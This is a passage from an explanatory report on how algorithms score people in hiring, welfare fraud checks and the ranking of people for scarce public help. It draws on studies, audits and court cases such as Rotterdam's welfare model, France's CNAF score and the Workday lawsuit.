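For example, one applicant has a background similar to those of thousands of earlier applicants. The model predicts a 30% chance with little uncertainty, so the bonus is only 2 points and the total is 32. The firm has rarely interviewed people with a second applicant's background. The prediction for this applicant is 26%, but it could be far too low, so the bonus is 9 points and the total is 35. A conventional model would select the first applicant for an interview, while the exploring model would select the second. As the firm interviews more people like the second applicant, the prediction becomes more certain and the bonus shrinks. The model then continues to select people from this group only if those interviewed turn out to be good candidates.

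Both types of algorithm picked people who were more likely to be hired than those the firm had chosen. The conventional one selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the firm had, while the exploring one selected a more diverse group. An employer who hears that accuracy and diversity conflict should therefore ask which type of algorithm the vendor tried.

The result has two limits. The firm had outcomes only for the people it had interviewed, so Li, Raymond and Bergman had to estimate how the others would have fared. They also measured quality mainly by whether the firm hired the person, which again reflects the employer's judgment rather than how well the person did the job. Even so, two algorithms working from the same records changed the shortlist in opposite directions, which suggests that algorithms do not have a single effect on who gets hired.

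### Language models as screeners

*Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2024), by the auditing firm BABL AI, describes Gem, a product that uses a language model to score each résumé against the recruiter's criteria. The software weights each criterion, combines the results into a score from 0 to 100%, and shows a ranked list.

The weights a recruiter gives each criterion can affect the ranking as much as the model does. For a sales job, experience might count for 60% and Spanish for 40%. A candidate who scores 90 for experience and 40 for Spanish then gets 70 overall and ranks above one who scores 60 and 80, who gets 68. If the recruiter swaps the weights, the first candidate falls to 60 and the second rises to 72. Neither candidate will know that the recruiter had this choice.

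Researchers test a model itself for bias by giving it the same résumé under different names. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities for entry-level jobs. The models gave higher scores to women than to men with similar qualifications, and lower scores to Black men. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points, depending on the employer's score threshold.

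Other audits have found larger effects, and not always in the same direction. According to PPC Land, University of Washington researchers found in 2024 that three language models favoured white-associated and male names when ranking résumés, and never preferred Black male names to white male ones. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%. With these details, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Instructions not to discriminate, which had worked in simpler tests, no longer removed the bias.

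The findings conflict partly because the studies used different models and tasks. The Washington team used models that measure how close two documents are in meaning, while An and colleagues asked chatbot-type models for a score. An employer cannot assume that a test that found no bias will hold for its own prompt or for the next version of the model. Newer models have already replaced the five that An and colleagues tested.

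Vendors also publish results from real applicants. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports that an analysis the company commissioned from the firm Secretariat found no evidence of disparate impact in six months of applications to Workday itself. The analysis covered only New York-area jobs in the five job profiles with the most applications. It excluded people who had not stated their gender or race, and Workday cautions that results may differ at other employers. Because this kind of test compares the grades of real applicants, differences in their qualifications can hide or imitate a bias. An audit with matched résumés avoids this problem by changing only the name.

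People who screen résumés without software are biased too. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to newspaper adverts in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 80,000 applications to over 100 big companies, and a distinctively Black name reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The later study measured each company's whole process, which may have included screening software, so it does not isolate human judgment.

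That 2.1-point gap is about the size of the effects that An and colleagues estimated, so these figures don't show that language models are clearly worse or clearly better than people. The bias is spread differently, though. Kline, Rose and Walters found that the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. In such a market, an applicant can find fairer treatment at another company, which is harder if many employers use the same biased model. But an outsider can test a model with thousands of matched résumés in an afternoon, which nobody can do with a hiring manager.

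*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models tend to choose résumés they wrote themselves over résumés written by people or other models, even when the quality of the content is held constant. This bias has no close parallel in the older research. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés. At those rates, a 20% chance of being shortlisted would rise to between about 25% and 32%. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

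These were simulations, and an applicant rarely knows which model an employer uses. But applicants can easily guess that it is one of the most popular chatbots, and paying for one could become a way to buy a higher ranking. Xu, Li and Jiang also found that simple measures targeting the model's ability to recognise its own writing reduced the bias by more than half, so an employer that knows about the problem can reduce it.

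### Interviews conducted by software

In a recorded interview, the applicant answers fixed questions on camera, and a recruiter watches later or software scores the answers. AI-led interviews add a voice that asks the questions. *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (BABL AI, 2026) describes how Eightfold's version works. A language model writes the questions from the job description, the candidate's résumé and a feedback form. A second program reads the questions aloud, and a third transcribes the answers. A mistake at one step carries into the next, so if the transcription software handles an applicant's accent badly, a good answer may reach the employer as a poor one.

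The best evidence on such interviews comes from a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel (2025), *Voice AI in Firms*. They worked with a recruitment firm filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines and randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters decided whom to hire after assessing the applicant's interview and standardised test results.

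Recruiters surveyed beforehand by Jabarian and Henkel did not expect the AI to do better. It led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. The last figure counts all applicants, not only those hired, and is almost the same as the rise in starts. The additional recruits therefore stayed about as long as others, so the figure does not show that the AI found people who were less likely to quit. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly, and 78% of those with a choice picked the AI.

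The transcripts suggest that offers rose because the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring. This is strong evidence that software can conduct a structured interview for a high-volume entry-level job, but it doesn't support letting software score the interview, because people did all the scoring. Recruiters also put more weight on the standardised test after AI interviews, which suggests they adjusted how they used the new material. The result may not hold for jobs where the interview is less standardised, or where applicants have more options and less patience.

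### The recruiter's list

Recruiters usually receive a sorted list of applicants with a grade or score next to each name. In *HiredScore Grades*, Weiniger tells recruiters to sort the list by grade and screen the person at the top first. She supports this with a comparison in which candidates with an A or B were more likely to reach an interview than candidates whom recruiters took in alphabetical order or by date of application. If the recruiters in that comparison could see the grades, the finding is partly circular, because recruiters who start with the As will interview more of them, whether or not they are better candidates.

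A coarse score also leaves many people tied. Eightfold's scale has only 11 possible values, so if a job drew the pymetrics average of 2,404 applications, at least 219 people would get the same score. With Spotlight's four grades, at least 601 people would get the same grade. Unless the software keeps a finer score in the background, the order within each group has to depend on something else, such as the application date. In that case, a person could lose to an equally graded person who applied a day earlier.

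The recruiter may then read 50 applications, invite eight people and fill the job. The applicant in 900th place has not failed a knockout question, and neither the software nor the recruiter has made a decision about them in particular. They may get a mass email when the vacancy closes, or hear nothing. Workday can accurately say that the employer was free to open any application and that its AI rejected nobody, but the ranking still ended this applicant's chances. A count of automatic rejections would not include this person, and the surveys of how often AI rejects people before human review probably miss many like them.

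Under Judge Lin's definition, applicants may join the age claim against Workday if its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and the employer received that result. Applicants whom Workday automatically rejected also qualify, but automatic rejection is not required.

Applicants can rarely tell whether an automated system has screened them. In a *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California proposed that applicants list every employer they had applied to through Workday. An outside administrator would then check the names against a confidential list of companies that had turned on Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight or Fetch. More than 15,000 people have joined the claim. In November 2026, Workday argued that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them,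 according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026). That may be a good legal argument, but it also shows how little applicants can find out, even with help from lawyers and a court.

### One model, many employers

A person turned down by one employer can usually try another. How much that helps depends on whether the second employer judges differently. In the pymetrics data, the average position's system did not recommend 41.8% of applications. If every employer rejected that share independently, few people would be rejected everywhere, but if they all used an identical model for the same kind of job, the same 41.8% would be rejected each time.

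| Employers applied to | Rejected by all, if judgments are independent | Rejected by all, if the model is identical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 41.8% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 41.8% |

Real hiring lies between the two columns. Human recruiters agree to some extent, because some applicants are better qualified than others and because recruiters share prejudices. One vendor's software can also give different clients different results, since pymetrics trained each client's model on that client's own employees. A shared tool is a concern to the extent that it moves the outcome closer to the right-hand column than the applicants' qualifications would explain.

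In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to measure how much different systems fail the same people. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. In their experiments, systems that shared training data reliably overlapped more. The experiments used census records and other public datasets, not job applications, so they support the idea that shared training data increases overlap but don't show how large the effect is in hiring.

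Employers can also lose from sharing a model. *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. If each firm makes its own ranking, a good candidate whom one underrates may still impress the other, but with a shared ranking both make the same mistake. The paper proves that the two firms together can end up with worse hires under a shared algorithm, even when it is more accurate than either firm's own judgment. Each firm may still do better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, in which case neither has a reason to stop.

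The plaintiffs suing Workday make this kind of argument. They contend that Workday's tools rely on historical hiring data and apply common screening logic across employers, according to the summary of their motion in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer rejected him. Workday replies, according to Bot Mutiny, that two different companies built the three tools, that the tools were trained on different data, and that each customer configures them for itself.

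Workday also points to the plaintiffs' own declarations, which describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the tools and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes a long run of rejections weaker evidence that a shared model was responsible, because a difficult job market or an applicant's own record can produce the same run. However, employers using the tools may still have rejected applicants at a much higher rate. A better test would compare how often the same applicants, applying for similar jobs, reached an interview at employers with and without the tools enabled.

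## Scoring citizens for fraud and error checks

Unlike a job applicant, a benefit claimant cannot apply elsewhere. A high score may lead the agency to ask for bank statements, visit the claimant's home or demand money back. People often call these scoring tools fraud detectors, but most predict incorrect payments, whatever the cause.

### Why agencies score claims

Benefit agencies base payments on what claimants report about their income, household and housing. The rules are complicated and people make mistakes, and the debt from an unnoticed overpayment grows every month. France's family-benefit agency, CNAF, and its local offices corrected €1.68 billion in payments in 2025, according to CNAF's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026). The agency had overpaid claimants by €1.27 billion and underpaid them by €409 million.

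An automatic comparison with other records corrected an average of €16, a document check €470 and an in-person check €5,730. France has about 700 inspectors who each carry out around 120 in-person checks a year, so the agency has good reason to choose carefully where to send them. CNAF credits better targeting for a rise of almost 45% in the value of detected fraud from 2022 to 2025, while the number of cases stayed at around 49,000. Its scoring model explains only part of that rise. In 2024 the model led to 26% of fraud cases and a specialist national unit to 30%, according to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026).

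The UK's DWP says Targeted Case Reviews have saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments, IBTimes UK reports. The department gave that figure while the machine-learning model was still on trial, so the figure is stronger evidence for the reviews than for the model.

Agencies also argue that good targeting spares honest claimants. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every welfare applicant at home, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). A model that picked out doubtful applications would disturb far fewer people, while random checks would miss most errors.

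All these agencies stress that staff make the final decision. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists three steps for Smart Check, Amsterdam's later model. One employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. These steps make it less likely that someone loses money because of a score alone, but they protect less against an unnecessary investigation, which only the first employee could prevent.

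### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model it had built with help from the consulting firm Accenture. Officials ranked recipients by score and investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. In 2023, WIRED and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports published an analysis of the model and its training data. The city had released the model and its code but refused to share the data, then accidentally included the data in the code behind some charts.

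The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, financial problems, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on such things as physical appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees, built in sequence so that each new tree corrected for the errors of the earlier ones. Each tree took a person through up to nine questions, such as whether they were female, and gave them a value. The software then combined the values into a score between 0 and 1.

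The target was whether an earlier investigation had found a breach of the rules. The city labelled these cases "fraud" even when the breach was unintentional, so someone who forgot to report a new flatmate could get the same label as someone who hid a job.

Some of the people selected only had to provide documents such as bank statements. Others received home visits in which investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and sometimes the loss of the benefit.

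To measure the effect of a single characteristic, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the data. It changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, kept everything else the same, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to exceed the high-risk threshold, which the journalists set at the top tenth of scores. In the same kind of test, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to exceed it as people with good Dutch. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to exceed it as a single Dutch man.

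Some differences shrank under this test. In the original data, parents' share of high scorers was almost 1.7 times their share of everyone in the data. When the journalists changed only parenthood, the ratio for people with one child was 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other things parents had in common, such as having been in a relationship.

The tests show that the model gave people different scores when only one characteristic changed. They cannot show whether the groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often, because the city did not release the outcomes of past investigations. But the training data give reason to doubt that the scores reflected actual differences in rule-breaking. About half the people in the data had a recorded breach, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. Some had been investigated because of anonymous tips, or because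 the city was checking a whole group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative set would have included about 880. Yet age affected the score more than any other feature, and the youngest people scored highest.

Rotterdam's evaluation found the model 50% more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. If that means precision, 1,000 investigations would find about 315 breaches instead of 210, and the other 685 people would have broken no rule. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who looked at the model's error rates for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". Both assessments can be true, because a model that is barely better than chance overall can still place more rule-breakers at the top of a list than random selection would. The city had to weigh finding about 100 more breaches a year, many of them possibly honest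 mistakes, against profiling 30,000 people in such detail.

The model's code included a test for over-represented groups, which Rotterdam confirmed it had not used. Other internal checks found bias, which remained after the city changed the inputs four times. The city paused the model in 2021 after external auditors found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of the data could bias the results, according to WIRED. The city later acknowledged that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

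### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair one

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefit scandal became public. The model screened new welfare applications, a job caseworkers normally do, and selected which ones to send to investigators. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases and save €2.4 million a year.

Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that shows how each feature affects the result. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

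The model learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict whether staff would consider a case "investigation-worthy". According to Lighthouse Reports, the city admitted that staff applied this label subjectively. More than half the training cases had the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of fairness for the first version of the model:

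| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the second measure and non-Dutch applicants on the other three. Amsterdam chose to equalise the third measure across groups because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of unjustified investigations.

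This choice does not protect innocent applicants equally. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones warranted investigation, by the city's subjective label. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would have satisfied the city's definition but flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 37% of the non-Dutch ones.

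The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors in the same way, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were biased in the opposite direction.

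To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the past cases used in training. For applicants with a non-Western nationality, they gave less weight to cases that had warranted investigation and more weight to cases that had not. They did the reverse for applicants with a Western nationality. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a suspicious application.

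After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had nearly the same share of wrong flags in tests. Internal testing also suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and non-parents grew, as did the nationality gap on the table's second measure. In the summer of 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications.

| Who or what chose the cases | Groups more likely to receive a wrong flag |
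|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First version of the model | Men, non-Dutch nationals and people with a non-Western nationality |
| Corrected version, in tests | Men and full-time parents, with little difference by nationality |
| Corrected version, in the live pilot | Women, by 22%, and Dutch nationals |

The model also flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and was no better than them at finding the ones that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, which is plausible because suspicious cases were much more common in the training data than in real life. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags but might not have removed the new bias. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed. Chance may account for some of the reversal, since a pilot of this size produces few wrong flags for each group.

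The city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023. Amsterdam estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

Opponents had raised objections that better results would not have resolved. The Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to drop the experiment. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

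Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, points out that ending the pilot meant going back to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. His criticism of the city is fair, but it doesn't justify keeping Smart Check, which flagged more people than caseworkers did without finding errors more reliably.

### The French family-benefit score

CNAF has used a risk model since 2010. The model gives each claimant a score between 0 and 1, according to the Dutch technology site Tweakers. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement by La Quadrature du Net, says the agency processes data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores every month. La Quadrature du Net is a digital rights group that is suing to stop the scoring.

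The model's target is an overpayment of at least €600 in total that has lasted at least six months, whether or not the claimant intended it. CNAF trained the current version, introduced in January 2026, on 12,000 randomly selected households that it had checked. Of these, 18% had such an overpayment. Random selection avoids the selective labels that weakened the Dutch models. CNAF also keeps the model unchanged for several years, so that the results of its own checks do not feed back into the scores.

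The model adds up weighted factors, and CNAF has published the weights. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) lists 17 factors for the main version. They include income, the amounts of several benefits, a partner without a job, a child over 19 and changes in self-employment. The agency left out nationality, gender, address, previous checks and records of how claimants use its website. It kept other sensitive information only if the benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments. For example, it kept a child's age because entitlements depend on it.

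A second version covers the months since France began pre-filling income declarations for two means-tested benefits, a change that reduces mistakes. The final score is the average of the two versions' scores, weighted by the number of months each covers. A household that scored 0.6 for the 6 months before the change and 0.4 for the 18 months after it would have a final score of 0.45. The older version will drop out of the average in March 2027. The pre-filled forms may prevent more debt than any score, because claimants accept 96% of them without asking for a correction.

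The model leads to fewer than 1% of CNAF's checks, as CNAF emphasises, but 92% of the checks in 2024 were automatic data comparisons, which a claimant may never notice. The model led to 166,000 checks that year. A third of them were in person, making up 46% of all in-person checks. Staff classed 7% of the checks the model prompted as fraud.

The ethics committee that advises CNAF has looked closely at lone parents. According to CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), 31% of lone-parent households have a large, lasting overpayment, compared with 18% of all households. Lone parents account for 27% of such overpayments, which implies they make up about 16% of claimants. Yet they receive 43% of the highest 5% of scores, and under the previous model they received 49% of the highest 1%.

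Lone parents' higher rate of overpayments does not by itself explain so large a share. A ranking can magnify a difference between groups, because people with several risk factors end up together at the top. To judge whether this is justified, CNAF would need to compare lone parents with other households that have the same score and see whether checks find overpayments equally often. The committee has asked for data on the checks that staff actually carry out under the new model.

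It also noted that lone parents would make up a smaller share of those checked if CNAF checked more people. They would be about half of the total if it checked 1% of households, and 40% to 43% if it checked 5%. The disparity would look smaller, even though the number of lone parents checked would rise from about 69,000 to well over 270,000.

In October 2024, 15 organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, took CNAF to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Ten more had joined by January 2026. In the dispute over discrimination, CNAF argues that it needs information about families and income to calculate benefits. The organisations reply, in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), that calculating a benefit harms nobody, whereas using the same information to select people for checks treats them less favourably. This distinction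 is strong, because a legitimate reason to hold information does not automatically justify every use of it.

An internal CNAF study found that people on several benefits, including minimum income support and housing aid, are over-represented among the highest 5% of scores. According to La Quadrature du Net, CNAF now says the study is not reliable or significant. The agency also told the court that its targeting tends by design to affect low-income households more than better-off ones, though it focuses less on those with no income at all. Some of this is unavoidable, since errors about income matter most where a benefit depends on income, but that does not settle how much of the burden of checks poorer families should carry.

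France's Defender of Rights, an independent official who handles complaints about discrimination and public services, gave the court an opinion in October 2025. La Quadrature du Net says the opinion confirmed that the algorithm discriminates. The current Defender, Claire Hédon, has warned more generally about automated checks in social security. In Entrevue's summary, someone wrongly flagged can have a payment suspended and spend weeks proving their good faith, and people can hardly challenge a score they do not know exists. The organisations expected a hearing in spring 2026, and CNAF was still using the model in April 2026.

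### Benefit models in Britain and food-stamp tools in America

Much less is public about the DWP's models. In February 2024 the department tested the fairness of one that helps select Universal Credit payments for possible fraud investigation. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes the results, which the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained. The DWP found statistically significant differences in referrals and outcomes for all four characteristics it examined: age, disability, marital status and nationality. It did not test for race, sex, sexual orientation or religion.

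The DWP concluded that it had no immediate concerns about discrimination, largely because a person always makes the decision. It also expected some differences by age and disability, because people in those groups receive Universal Credit at a higher rate. That could explain why these groups account for more referrals in total, but not why the model might select a larger share of their members. Redactions hide which age groups or nationalities fare worse, and whether disabled people are more or less likely to be wrongly referred. The analysis did not mention automation bias, although the department relies on human judgment as its main safeguard. The DWP said it would repeat the analysis every quarter.

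The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is trialling machine learning to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. The department says it is running the trial under existing equality standards and will consider alternatives if the model does not perform as expected. It keeps some selection criteria secret so that people cannot exploit them.

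The Lab's finding that 21% of reviews reveal a payment error is hard to interpret without knowing how often random reviews would reveal one. Random checks found a breach for about 21% of recipients in Rotterdam and a large overpayment for 18% of households in France. Those figures cover different errors under different rules, so they cannot serve as a British baseline, but they show that a 21% rate is not in itself evidence of good targeting.

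Marketplace reports that US states are buying untested AI tools that scan food-stamp applications for errors before any benefits go out. A false positive can therefore delay a correct application from a family that may need the money for that week's meals. The French and Dutch models mostly led to checks on people who already received benefits or, in Amsterdam's case, on applicants whom an investigator would then examine. States should measure how long flagged applications take, as well as how many errors the software finds.

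### SyRI and the EU ban on social scoring

Before Rotterdam paused its model, a Dutch court had ruled on a government risk-scoring system called SyRI (System Risk Indication). SyRI allowed Dutch public bodies to combine records such as those on work, tax, property, debts and benefits. The software compared these records with a secret risk model and produced reports on people who might be breaking benefit, tax or labour rules. The government used it in selected, mostly poor neighbourhoods and did not have to tell people it had a report on them.

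On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But it held that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and privacy, mainly because the system was too opaque to verify. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not check whether SyRI discriminated. It also found that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life, even if no investigation follows.

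The judgment left SyRI without a legal basis, and the government did not appeal, but it did not outlaw fraud scoring in general. Rotterdam's model relied on other powers and continued until the following year. The court's reasoning about secrecy still matters for newer systems. CNAF's publication of its code partly addresses the court's concern, while the DWP's confidential criteria would be harder to reconcile with that reasoning.

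The EU's AI Act goes further for one kind of scoring. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to either of two kinds of bad treatment:

- treatment in a setting unrelated to the one in which the data originated
- treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour or its seriousness

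The ban applies to private companies as well as public bodies. A welfare office would probably breach it on both grounds if it cut people's payments because an AI system gave them a low score for their behaviour on social media. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the similar example of a welfare agency that predicts fraud from facts with no apparent relevance to it, such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse.

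The ban does not cover every score a government gives its citizens. Under the same guidelines, an agency may assess the risk of fraud using relevant, lawfully collected data. Hand-written rules, however harsh, generally fall outside the Act's definition of AI. The Act also does not govern how the DWP or an American state treats its claimants.

CNAF calculates the French score mainly from its own benefit records and uses it to check those same benefits, so the first ground is a poor fit. A challenge on the second would have to show that the checks are unjustified or disproportionate. CNAF would point to the overpayments it recovers, while its opponents would point to the lone parents and low-income families who face most of the scrutiny.

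## Ranking people for scarce help

A high score can lead to a visit from an inspector for a benefit claimant, but it may be the only way to get priority for people who need a home, a training place or protection from violence. When ranking people for this kind of help, the more serious mistake is usually to miss someone who needs it.

Suppose 1,000 families ask a council for intensive support. The council has 100 places, and 200 of the families are in serious trouble. If the software ranks 60 of those 200 in the top 100, the other 140 get no place. The 40 families ranked too high suffer no harm, but each takes a place that one of the 140 needed.

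Few of the 140 are likely to complain. A claimant under investigation usually finds out eventually, but a family in 300th place may know only that nobody has called back. If the family's situation gets worse, the council has no particular reason to connect that with the ranking. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the ranking works.

### Allegheny County's child-protection score

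Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help with one decision, which is whether a call screener and a supervisor should investigate a report of suspected abuse or neglect. The tool uses more than 100 factors from linked records about the family, according to the county's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), and produces a score from 1 to 20. The highest scores trigger a protocol that makes an investigation the default, but a supervisor can decide against one. In the first two years, staff followed the default in 61% of the cases that triggered the protocol, according to the county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

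Allegheny County says on its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the score estimates how likely a child is to experience harm within two years. The model itself predicts only whether the county would remove the child from home after an investigation. That choice is understandable, because removals are recorded and much abuse is not. But officials and judges decide on removals, and if they took children from poor families more readily in the past, the model will treat poverty as a sign of danger.

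The first version also predicted whether a child would be reported again within two years if staff did not investigate the first report. The screener saw the highest score that any child in the family received on either target. The county's methodology report, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), gives the example of a family in which an older child scored 12 for removal and 15 for another report, a younger child scored 7 and 11, and the screener saw 15. A second report may come from a persistent neighbour, and the county found that this target had a weaker link to serious abuse and neglect. It later dropped the target.

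A high score is also less clearly a benefit here than in housing. It may protect a child or bring the family services, but parents can experience an investigation as a threat, so false positives do harm too. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) found that racial differences in outcomes shrank after the tool was introduced, with suggestive evidence that the difference in removals disappeared. The county commissioned the evaluation. It also changed other policies and practices around the same time, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement. According to the county, the findings closely match those of two independent studies, one of them a randomised trial of a similar model in Colorado.

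### Scoring homeless people

Many American communities have ranked homeless people with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). An interviewer asks about risks such as time without housing, hospital visits, drug use and violence, and each risk adds points, up to 17 for a single adult. In the second version, a score of 0 to 3 led to no housing recommendation, 4 to 7 pointed towards short-term help with rent, and 8 or more towards permanent housing with support services.

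The score depends on what people are willing to tell a stranger. Suppose two women have fled violence and use drugs. One says so and gets 8 points. The other keeps quiet because she fears losing her children, and gets 6, too few to be in the group for permanent housing. A caseworker who knows the scoring can also coach a client. Researchers found that the questionnaire tended to give white people higher scores, and in December 2020 OrgCode, the consultancy behind it, announced that it would phase out the questionnaire.

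Allegheny County replaced its questionnaire that year with a model that uses administrative records. The model predicts whether someone who stays homeless will go to jail, enter a psychiatric hospital or make frequent emergency-room visits in the following year. People no longer have to describe their worst experiences to earn points. However, someone who has just moved to the county, or who avoids hospitals, may have few records for the model to use. The predicted outcomes also leave out some harms, such as an assault that the victim never reports.

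### Austria's three groups of jobseekers

The questionnaire and the Allegheny models put the people at greatest risk first, but Austria's employment service, the AMS, planned to give the most support to people in the middle. From 2016 it developed a statistical model that estimated each jobseeker's chance of working a certain number of days within a set period. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, lists ten inputs: age group, gender, nationality group, education, health limitations, caring duties, occupation, previous career, the regional job market and how long the case had been open.

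The model sorted people into three groups by their job prospects. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) describes how the groups were defined, and PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes the support each would get.

| Group | Estimated prospects | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | Good chance of a job within six months | Quick placement in a job |
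| Middle | Between the other two | Intensive support from the full range of services |
| Low | Poor outlook for the next two years | 90–95% of measures, but no expensive specialist training |

The inputs did not include motivation, debt, addiction or housing, and education had only three levels. Advisers were supposed to fill these gaps in an interview and make the final assessment themselves.

Gender and age were inputs, so the model could reproduce employers' prejudices even if its predictions were accurate. If employers avoid hiring older women, an older woman's estimated chance of finding work goes down. That could move her from the high group to the middle, where she would get more support, or from the middle group to the low, where she would lose access to the expensive courses.

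The AMS intended to make the model compulsory for advisers from January 2021. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned it, partly because it saw no adequate legal basis for the processing. A court overturned the ban that December, but Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) annulled that judgment three years later. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the lower court ruled for the AMS again on 1 September 2025, because advisers kept the power to decide. It also reports that the court allowed no further ordinary appeal.

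The AMS won in court too late to save the model. Its head, Johannes Kopf, says in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* that the ban had forced the AMS to delete its data and almost all of a project worth about €2.5 million. He does not plan to revive the project.

### When spending stands in for illness

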